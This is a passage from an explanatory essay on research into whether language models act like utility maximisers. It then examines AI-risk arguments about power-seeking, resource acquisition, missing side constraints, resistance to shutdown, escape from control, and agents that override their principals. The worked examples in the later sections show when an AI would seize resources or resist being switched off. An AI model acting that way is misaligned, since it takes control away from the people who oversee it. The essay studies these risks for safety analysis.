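Bellot and colleagues assumed that the AI they were trying to predict maximises expected utility. Since early 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. Language models are easier to test than people because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and have it answer each one with no memory of the others. If the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, researchers can also read the scores it gives to possible answers.

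### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed these in pairs to 23 language models, 18 with public weights and five proprietary, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used a program to select the most informative ones. They asked about each selected pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

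A model may choose x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. Economists and psychologists handle such wavering with a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Mazeika and colleagues used a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

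P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A computer looks for the means and variances that best match the model's answers.

Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of ½. The formula predicts that the model will choose x over y and y over z 84% of the time each, and x over z 98% of the time. If the model usually chose z over x instead, no set of means would fit all three answers well.

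The gaps between these utilities come from how often the model changes its answer when comparing the same two options, whereas the gaps between vNM utilities come from choices between gambles, so the two may differ. If a model never changed its answers, any large enough gaps would fit them, and only the order of the utilities would be meaningful. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for vNM utilities.

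Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a loop, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce loops in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to expected utility when the options were lotteries. For example, their utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing was closer to the average of their utilities for $100 and for nothing. The same pattern appeared when the lottery depended on an event whose probability the model had to estimate itself, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028.

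Mazeika and colleagues found that, in large models, a simple formula could estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity almost as accurately as the direct fit could. The network therefore holds information about the ranking, although this does not show that it uses the information to choose. They also asked open questions, such as which museum painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

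Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities that language models assign to human lives in different countries. They fitted a curve of the form a × ln N + b to a model's utility for N lives in each country, then found the numbers of lives that had equal utility. By this method, one Japanese life had about the same utility for OpenAI's GPT-4o as ten American lives. The model may still answer no when asked directly whether it has such a preference.

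The method forces a model to answer A or B, which limits what it can show about whether models have utilities. An even split between two outcomes could mean either indifference or one of the gaps that Thornley describes. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisive and consistent a model's answers were, which does not tell the two apart. Combining answers from both orders of the outcomes also hides some behaviour, because a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, and the fit treats it as indifferent.

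### When a model's scores are utilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ).

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only "A" and "B" have any real chance of being chosen, with scores of 2 and 1. The model outputs "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of ½.

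*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this rule gives exactly the same probabilities as a random utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden described in 1972. In McFadden's model, each option has a fixed utility plus random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The scores correspond to the utilities, and the temperature corresponds to the size of the noise. Anyone with a language model's weights can read its scores directly, whereas an economist has to estimate a person's utilities from her choices.

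This identity holds for any scores. A model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" gives "Paris" a high score, but that isn't evidence of a preference for Paris. The model also scores tokens in a particular prompt, whereas a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. Softmax allows an investment's score to change when its label changes from A to B. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave like stable preferences.

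They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. Every model gave a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. The other results were more mixed:

| Model | Triples without a loop | Identical portfolios | Inferior option added | Risk aversion (β) |
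|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 98.3% | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 95.7% | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 96.8% | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 99.4% | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 98.6% | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.4% | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 100% | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 85.7% | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
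| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 100% | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 98.7% | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Loops were rare in almost every model. (The table gives 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although Buchanan and Foster's text puts the lowest score at 95.7%.)

The third column shows the results when A and B were the same portfolio. A score of 1 means the model gave both letters the same probability, and 0 means it always gave the same letter. Most of the models scored close to 0. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical but can decide a close choice between different ones.

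Suppose a model scores portfolio Y 1 point higher than portfolio X based on what they offer, but adds 2 points to whichever comes first. If X comes first, X leads by 1 point and the model chooses it 73% of the time. If Y comes first, Y leads by 3 points and the model chooses it 95% of the time. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the two leads, (3 − 1)/2, and conclude that the model prefers Y by 1 point, even though an investor who asked only once, with X first, would usually get X. They made this correction before they looked for loops, so the near-perfect transitivity describes the corrected preferences.

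For the fourth column, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. In a random utility model of this kind, this should not change the odds between the original two. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the vNM independence axiom. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 50/50 choice into 94/6. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

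They also estimated each model's attitude to risk by fitting the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model is averse to risk, and all twelve had one. Suppose the options are a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. With Qwen 3 (8B)'s β of 0.0031, the riskier portfolio scores 6.9 and the safer one 4.6. With Ministral 3's β of 0.0114, they score −1.4 and 3.6. On these estimates, Ministral 3, Llama 3.1 (8B), Gemma 2 and GPT-4o would prefer the safer portfolio, and the other eight models would prefer the riskier one.

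Finally, Buchanan and Foster changed Llama 3.1 (8B)'s attitude to risk by training it to make the difference between its scores for A and B match the difference in V for a chosen β. They added penalties for favouring a position or responding to an inferior option. On portfolio pairs not used in training, a target of 0.0001 produced a β of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. Both are close, but they miss by about four standard errors. The targets therefore lie outside the 95% intervals, although Buchanan and Foster say the intervals contain them. Training almost eliminated the position bias, but the more cautious version had more loops than the original model and responded more to an inferior option.

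The trained model's scores fit the formula almost perfectly, and those scores determine its answers. Within this narrow task, the model comes close to having a utility function that causes its choices. But Buchanan and Foster had to train it to behave this way, and the network may have learned to approximate V without squaring the numbers and multiplying by β.

### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

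Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less stability when they asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, all answering without reasoning. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six sets of stories of differing severity and presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

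In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles matched the more probable answer for every pair. If a coin toss settled each of the 21 pairs, only about one set in 416 would fit a ranking. However, in only 8 sets the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be switching at random between several rankings, and only 13 sets fitted that description.

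GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. The order of presentation strongly affected most of the models. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and level of severity, and in 26 of the 30 comparisons the ranking changed or loops appeared in different places. In one case, reversing the order moved the violation Grok had ranked worst of the seven down to sixth place.

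When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any of the individual sets. A made-up example shows how averaging can create a ranking that was never there:

| | Chooses x over y | Chooses y over z | Chooses x over z |
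|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 65% |

In set 1, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. In set 2, all three results are reversed. The averages still put x first, y second and z third, as if the model had a consistent ranking.

This is also a criticism of Thurstonian fitting, which combines answers from both orders before fitting the utilities, and of the correction that Buchanan and Foster used. How serious it is depends on why the answers differ. If a model favours the first option by a constant amount, combining the orders removes the bias and recovers a real ranking. But if changing the order also changes how the model compares the options, the average may not match any of its actual choices. Wasson and colleagues' own averages also combine stories of different severity, and a model might reasonably rank disloyalty above unfairness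 in one story and below it in another.

### Answers after reasoning

The models in these moral and financial tests had to answer immediately. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether several families of models obeyed the vNM axioms, both with and without writing out their reasoning before answering. The models obeyed the axioms more often when they could reason first. Without reasoning, they often failed even basic requirements.

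Tak and colleagues then looked closely at one small model, Qwen-3-4B. When it could reason, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected amount of money between a sure sum and a gamble with a stated probability. A model that follows this rule would turn down a guaranteed $5 for a 10% chance of $100, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Qwen-3-4B's utility for money was nearly linear, and it showed little sign of giving losses more weight than gains.

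This result limits how far Buchanan and Foster's finding that every model is risk-averse can be generalised. Their two Qwen models were risk-averse when they had to answer immediately, while a smaller model from the same family was almost risk-neutral when it could reason. The tasks also differed, so reasoning may not fully explain the gap.

A model that writes out the expected value of each option and bases its answer on the calculation would be using a literal decision rule, at least for problems that state every prize and probability. The rule would be something like Bernoulli's five steps, with money in place of utility. But Qwen-3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance, even though Tak and colleagues had tried to word the choice neutrally.

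The model's attitude to risk also depended on the emotion the prompt assigned to it. When Tak and colleagues told the model that it was afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it that it was angry, it accepted more gambles, including some with a lower expected value than the guaranteed amount. A utility function fitted to its answers may therefore describe the character it is playing in one prompt and fail to predict its choices in another.

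### Testing for every possible inconsistency

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing models more systematically, using representation theorems. A representation theorem, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, proves that behaviour satisfies certain conditions if and only if some utility function, set of probabilities or both would fit it. Testing only a few axioms can miss an inconsistency, but if a model's answers meet all the conditions of the right theorem, no further test of the same answers can find an inconsistency of the kind the theorem covers.

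One of Andrews's tests checks for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone could sell it two tickets for a total of $1.10, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The seller would pay out $1 either way and keep 10 cents. Andrews measures inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of stakes, which here is 5 cents because the two tickets have total stakes of $2. This measure is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are consistent.

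For purchases, Andrews uses Afriat's theorem to measure how far budgets would have to shrink before any inconsistency disappeared. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The woman who bought more of whichever fruit cost more spent $10 each week, when the other week's basket would have cost $8. Her choices stop contradicting each other once the budgets in the comparison fall below 80% of what she spent, so she scores 0.8. He reports that in a 2023 study GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in four kinds of budget problem, higher than people in comparable experiments. Those problems involved only two goods and few budgets, which gave the model fewer chances to contradict itself.

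His remaining test uses a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to check whether a model's choices combine its beliefs with its utilities. A model might give consistent probabilities and have consistent preferences over goods, but make investments that don't reflect those probabilities.

None of these tests needs a human to supply the right answers, so developers could also use the scores to train models to be more consistent. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions, because a model need not give the same answers when playing a cautious pensioner as when playing a trader. He also stresses that consistency is not enough for good behaviour, because a model with terrible goals could pass every test.

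### Whether a preferred prize improves a model's work

A utility function could fit a model's choices between outcomes without influencing anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models rewards for good work, chosen from outcomes the models had ranked highly. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

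The researchers first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four areas. Three involved saving people of various religions, people of various nationalities, and animals of various species, and the fourth involved political policies. On pairs not used in the fitting, the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and area. The models also almost always gave higher utility to saving more members of the same group.

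Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's work was the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

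| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred prizes. A preferred prize did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while an instruction to try hard reliably improved it in 25. That instruction also made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, while the preferred prize added fewer than two.

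The result for prizes does not by itself rule out that a model maximises utility. The fitted utilities have no natural zero, so they don't show whether a model would rather have a given prize than nothing. A model might prefer saving 60 elephants to saving one cockroach, but still prefer saving the cockroach to saving nothing. If trying harder has no downside for the model, it should do its best for either prize, and the judges would see no difference between the two results.

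Telling the models to try hard produced work that easily beat their work under the ordinary prompt, so they had not been doing their best. With a highly ranked prize on offer, their win rate against the same prompt was only 48.6%. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a competition with no stated prize. Policies are a harder test, because a model that opposed a policy would have a reason to lose. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion, but a larger gap in utility did not significantly raise the win rate for policies or in any other area.

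To check whether the models had lacked time to think about the prize, Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, and again found no effect. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when offered a preferred prize, 59.5% when offered a dispreferred one and 57.3% when offered none.

The models may not have believed that anyone would deliver the prize, and the experiment did not test this directly. Disbelief would matter little to a maximiser that could try harder with no downside, since even a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives would be a reason to do so. If effort has some downside for the model, disbelief could explain the result. The models did worse work for harmful prizes, so they cannot have ignored every prize as fiction, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, developers train models to avoid helping with harm,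 and a model could react to a harmful phrase without believing that the sponsor exists.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned in forced choices are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for the risk that a model will secretly work harder towards outcomes it ranks highly, but less reassuring when someone asks a model to make the same kind of choice in practice. A model that ranks lives by nationality in a questionnaire might do the same when it helps a charity decide where to send aid. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

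They did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that preferences might begin to guide behaviour in future models or in other settings. A writing competition also lets a model act on a preference only by writing better or worse, whereas an AI agent that works for hours with access to the web and other software has many more ways to act on one.

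## Which arguments about AI risk need a literal maximiser

Many people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous make four claims about it. They say that it will seek power, that it will want resources without limit, that it will have no side constraints (rules it keeps even when breaking them would serve its goal), and that it will resist shutdown. Some of them derive all four from the premise that an advanced agent maximises expected utility. But Shah's construction gives a utility function even to a robot that only twitches, so each claim needs at least one further assumption:

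- Outcome utility: the agent cares only about the resulting state of the world.
- No satiation: the agent always gains something from having more.
- Wide scope: the agent considers actions outside its assigned task.
- Long horizon: the agent cares about what happens far in the future.

### Seizing resources to protect a house

Suppose an AI system cares only that one particular house is still standing in fifty years. Its utility is 1 if the house stands and 0 if it doesn't. At present the house has a 99% chance of standing. If the system seized enough resources to guard the house against fires and floods, the chance would rise to 99.5%. If it tried and failed, people would fight back and the chance would fall to 50%. With a probability p of failure, the attempt has an expected utility of

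(1 − p) × 0.995 + p × 0.5 = 0.995 − 0.495p.

This is more than 0.99 only if p is less than 0.005/0.495, or about 1%.

The system's goal is only one house, but it still has a reason to seize resources, because they would make the house slightly safer. Greater capability strengthens that reason. Of two systems with this same goal, one with a 10% chance of failing to seize other people's resources would leave them alone, while one with a 0.1% chance would take them. People who watched the weaker system behave well for years would learn little about how the stronger one would behave.

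A shorter horizon weakens the incentive. If the system's goal covered only the next week, the house might already have a 99.99% chance of standing. Even a seizure that made the house perfectly safe would be worth trying only if its chance of failure was below 0.02%. A narrow scope removes the incentive, because a system that only chooses between ways of repairing the roof never evaluates a seizure.

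The system in the example could just notice that a seizure would help and would almost certainly succeed, without calculating 0.995 − 0.495p. The claim about power requires an agent that reliably finds and uses effective ways to reach its goal, by whatever mechanism.

### Resources, side constraints and shutdown

An agent wants resources without limit if each extra unit always adds more utility than the agent loses by getting it. A system whose utility is the number of paperclips in the world meets this condition if getting more resources uses up few enough of those it already has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a fixed target might not prevent this. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans describes Bostrom's example of a system that has to make a million paperclips. The system can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it may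 keep using resources to make more or to count again.

However, the benefit of counting again soon becomes tiny. Once the system assigns a 99.9999% probability to having finished, another count can add at most a millionth of its full utility. Any larger expected downside, such as a small risk that people will object, is enough to stop it. A fixed target therefore leads the system to take ever more resources only if taking more has almost no downside.

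The claim about side constraints depends most directly on the assumption that utility depends only on outcomes. An agent that compares only outcomes has no reason to keep a rule when breaking it leads to a better one. But the vNM axioms allow utility to depend on actions too. Suppose the system that protects the house loses 0.01 of utility if it steals other people's property. Theft raises the chance of the house standing by at most 0.005, so the system won't steal. If the house had only a 60% chance of standing, theft could add 0.395 and might be worth the penalty. A penalty of more than 1 would rule out theft in every case, because the house is never worth more than 1.

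Even that penalty can fail if it counts thefts over the whole future, because the system might steal once now to stop itself from stealing twice later. A designer who wants a stricter rule has to make the system judge each action by whether it is theft.

An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it could do more for its goal by staying on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The robot may want only one cup, so the argument holds without the assumption of no satiation. But the robot has no reason to resist shutdown after the coffee arrives. To resist, it also has to know about the switch and be able to affect it.

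Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI might choose to leave a person in control of its off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4. If the owner can tell when the plan is bad and would then switch the robot off, for a value of 0, leaving her the switch has an expected value of 0.8. Gans points out that this works only because the robot's goal is to do what its owner wants. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the shutdown that she disliked its plan, but its goal gives no weight to her preferences.

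| Claim | Outcome utility | No satiation | Wide scope | Long horizon | Computed utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks power | Yes, or history utility that rewards later events | No | Yes | Long enough for power to be useful | No |
| Wants resources without limit | Yes, or history utility that rewards later events | Yes, unless more resources cost almost nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lacks side constraints | Yes | No | No | No | No |
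| Resists shutdown | Yes, or history utility that rewards later events | No | Must include the switch | Must extend past the shutdown | No |

The entries about history utility allow for agents such as the robot whose goal is to twitch as often as possible, which therefore has a reason to guard its power supply.

### Tarsney's decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether most goals would lead an agent to seek power. He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree with choice points, chance events and a finite number of final outcomes. The agent has a utility for each final outcome and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical of arguments that the threat of exploitation would make every advanced agent satisfy it. The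 assumption concerns only which branch the agent takes, so an agent can satisfy it without calculating anything.

Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance of its goals. Every outcome is equally likely to get a high utility, every pattern of utilities is possible, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give them a wider range of probabilities.

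Suppose one door leads to outcome x, and another leads to a choice between x and y. If the agent prefers y, it takes the second door. If it prefers x, both doors are equally good and it picks one at random. If the two preferences are equally likely, it has a 75% chance of taking the second door. Tarsney proves that a randomly chosen agent is always more likely to choose the position with more power when that position offers everything the other does and something else. If the position also widens the range of possibilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

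A weaker version holds when the two positions offer different outcomes. In Tarsney's example, an agent can choose freely between outcomes 1 and 2, or accept a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. An agent that likes both 3 and 4 better than 1 and 2 will accept the toss, but if each utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, about 71% of agents will take the free choice.

But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other two at 50% each. In the second, it can raise one outcome to 60% and leave the others at 20% each.

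| The agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One outcome worth 1 and two worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable chooses the first position, while one that finds few acceptable chooses the second. To predict which choice is more common, an observer needs to know something about the agents' goals.

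The result is more informative about what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other position can have a higher expected utility, and a position close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might therefore take large risks to get absolute power. Tarsney thinks his results may predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking power has many drawbacks.

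The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that even his simplest results matter in practice, because they show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. The seizure in the house example is a risk of this kind.

Tarsney also leaves out how AI systems get their goals and whether their power would conflict with ours. He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to seeking it. But developers choose how to train AI systems, so real goals are not random draws. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If everyone at a table would accept any pizza topping that someone else asked for, each person has absolute power over the pizza. If they want different things and refuse to give way, they can't all have that power,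 and advanced AI systems could be in that position with us.

### Whether a paperclip AI would lose control of its own creation

Gans argues that even an AI system that always has a use for more resources might choose not to seek power. He uses a model that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein call the jungle, where the stronger of two agents can take whatever the weaker one has. If such an AI is stronger than everyone, it takes everything. If it starts out weak, it must first use resources to become stronger. Suppose it uses 6 units of resources to overpower each further person and gains 10 by doing so. It will then continue until nobody is stronger than it is.

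Gans adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. A paperclip AI that switched on such a specialist would face the same problem humans faced when they switched on the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger, would seek power for its own purposes, and would take the paperclip AI's resources. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI will never switch on the specialist. It will still create AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because those can't take anything from it.

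The paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power or had finished its work, so it would keep resources for itself.

Gans's argument works best if losing control is certain. An expected utility maximiser would consider the chance that the specialist stays obedient. Suppose the paperclip AI can make a thousand paperclips on its own, a billion with an obedient specialist, and none with a disobedient one. If its utility is the number of paperclips, it should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of obedience is above one in a million. If its utility stopped rising at two thousand paperclips, the chance would have to be above one half. Gans's argument is therefore least likely to restrain a literal maximiser whose utility has no upper limit.

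Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent, or can bind its improved self to its original goal. In *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans, 2018), he says the greater risk may be a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

### What economists know about disloyal agents

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Suppose a shop has an 80% chance of a good month if its manager works hard and a 60% chance if she doesn't. Working hard takes effort that she values at $10. The owner can't see how hard she works, so he offers a bonus for a good month. Working hard raises her chance of getting the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile. With a $50 bonus, she expects to earn 0.8 × $50 = $40 for $10 worth of effort. The extra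 $30 is an agency rent, which she receives because the owner can't observe her effort.

The economist Robin Hanson used this theory to argue against a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems keep getting better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, while some of them seek influence for themselves, and humans gradually lose control. Hanson took the scenario to mean that agency rents and the losses from delegation would become catastrophic.

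In his Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replies that the large literature on principals and agents contains nothing like this. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational and still find that they earn modest rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and doubts that she would be worse off with a more capable adviser. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be a radical exception has to explain why.

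In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it did not. In his scenario, AI systems could earn ordinary rents and build up wealth while humans also became richer. The danger would come later, if the AI systems used that wealth in a conflict with humans. Models of delegation estimate what an agent can earn from its job, but they don't cover what it does with the money afterwards.

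Carlier and Davidson also consider scenarios in which an AI reaches its goal in a harmful way that nobody anticipated. Most economic models rule out such accidents because they assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model without this assumption. Someone who rewards an AI for cutting carbon dioxide without knowing that one method would kill everyone "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

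Hanson answered that real employers are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused problems that existing models failed to capture. He also thought the complaint about sensitive assumptions could apply to any theory. Carlier and Davidson conceded that the accident scenario requires unawareness on a much larger scale than we see among humans, and that this counts against it. But they thought a sudden, massive gap in intelligence could still produce unawareness on that scale.

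The agent's ability to escape punishment also matters. If the shop owner could fine the manager $30 after a bad month, a $20 bonus after a good one would be enough, and her rent would disappear. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objects that Hanson relies on institutions or rivals to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson think people would quickly stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. A commenter replied that people might keep using them if the losses were small at first and the benefits large.

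Researchers have continued to take the economic approach. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that mechanism design, the economics of designing rules and incentives, already has concepts for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. S. Phelps and R. Ranson published a study in 2023, and one of them reported in a comment on Hanson's post that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task. This is evidence of a conflict between principal and agent, but not of the scale of loss that Hanson and his critics were arguing about.

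### Agents that only partly maximise

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts that a utility maximiser would have a reason to control nearly everything, at least for many goals. But she thinks a system can tend to bring about a result without taking every opportunity to. She calls such systems pseudo-agents. Since exact maximisation takes too much computation, any physical system with a goal is a pseudo-agent to some degree. A thermostat is near one end of the range, and a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68°F is near the other.

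Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could do the job well without searching for new ways to make the house tidy, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent. Similarly, an AI system could try to make Walmart profitable by planning strategy and forecasting sales, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour.

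Competition might favour such systems. A customer who wants an AI system to reach her goal without supervision has a reason to buy something closer to a maximiser. But if a maximiser does great damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, she also has a reason to avoid one. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. However, a buyer may ignore harm to other people, so the market could still favour systems closer to maximisers than is good for society.

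Grace also points out that an agent needs a long horizon to benefit from transforming the world. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better training. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little reason to build systems that do.

In one of her hopeful scenarios, most customers want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, instead of systems that act on the world. Since 2022, companies have also built AI agents that work towards a goal for hours on their own. These agents aren't necessarily consistent maximisers, and the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

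### Preferences over actions

A designer might also build a system whose utility function favours safe behaviour. Suppose one trading program maximises only profit. A second program could assign a utility of 1 to copying the first program's trade when that trade is legal, 1 to making no trade when that trade is illegal, and 0 to anything else. The second program also maximises a utility function, but an illegal trade always has a utility of 0, however profitable it would be. When the first program's trades are all legal, the second makes the same amount of money.

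Developers could try training the profit-seeking program first and then training another to imitate only its legal trades. That would roughly double the cost of training. Somebody would also have to run the profit-seeking program, so this method would give no protection if that program was already dangerous enough to escape. Training a program to trade legally is also difficult because profits arrive every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers might use language models to judge trades more quickly, but a trading program could then learn to exploit the models' mistakes.

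A training method called MONA applies a similar idea by rewarding a system for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's approval, but not for later results. The system therefore gains nothing from preparing several steps ahead to interfere with its own reward. The overseer can still approve steps that seem likely to be useful later, but only if she recognises them.

Other designs limit an agent's scope. For example, a chess program considers only legal moves, and an AI system that writes code might have code quality as its only goal. Defenders of these designs expect responsible companies to prefer them, partly because nobody wants an unpredictable system near valuable data. They accept that this preference may weaken if companies start racing to build systems far more capable than people, or give AI systems broad authority over the world.

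### What training and competition might produce

The case for AI risk in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not need a coherence theorem. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training without choosing the systems' goals, and that training on difficult problems strengthens whatever solves them, including the tendency to look for another way when a plan fails. They say that systems with this tendency "go hard". They also argue that the resulting goals will probably differ from the ones the developers intended, a point expressed in the chapter title "You Don't Get What You Train For".

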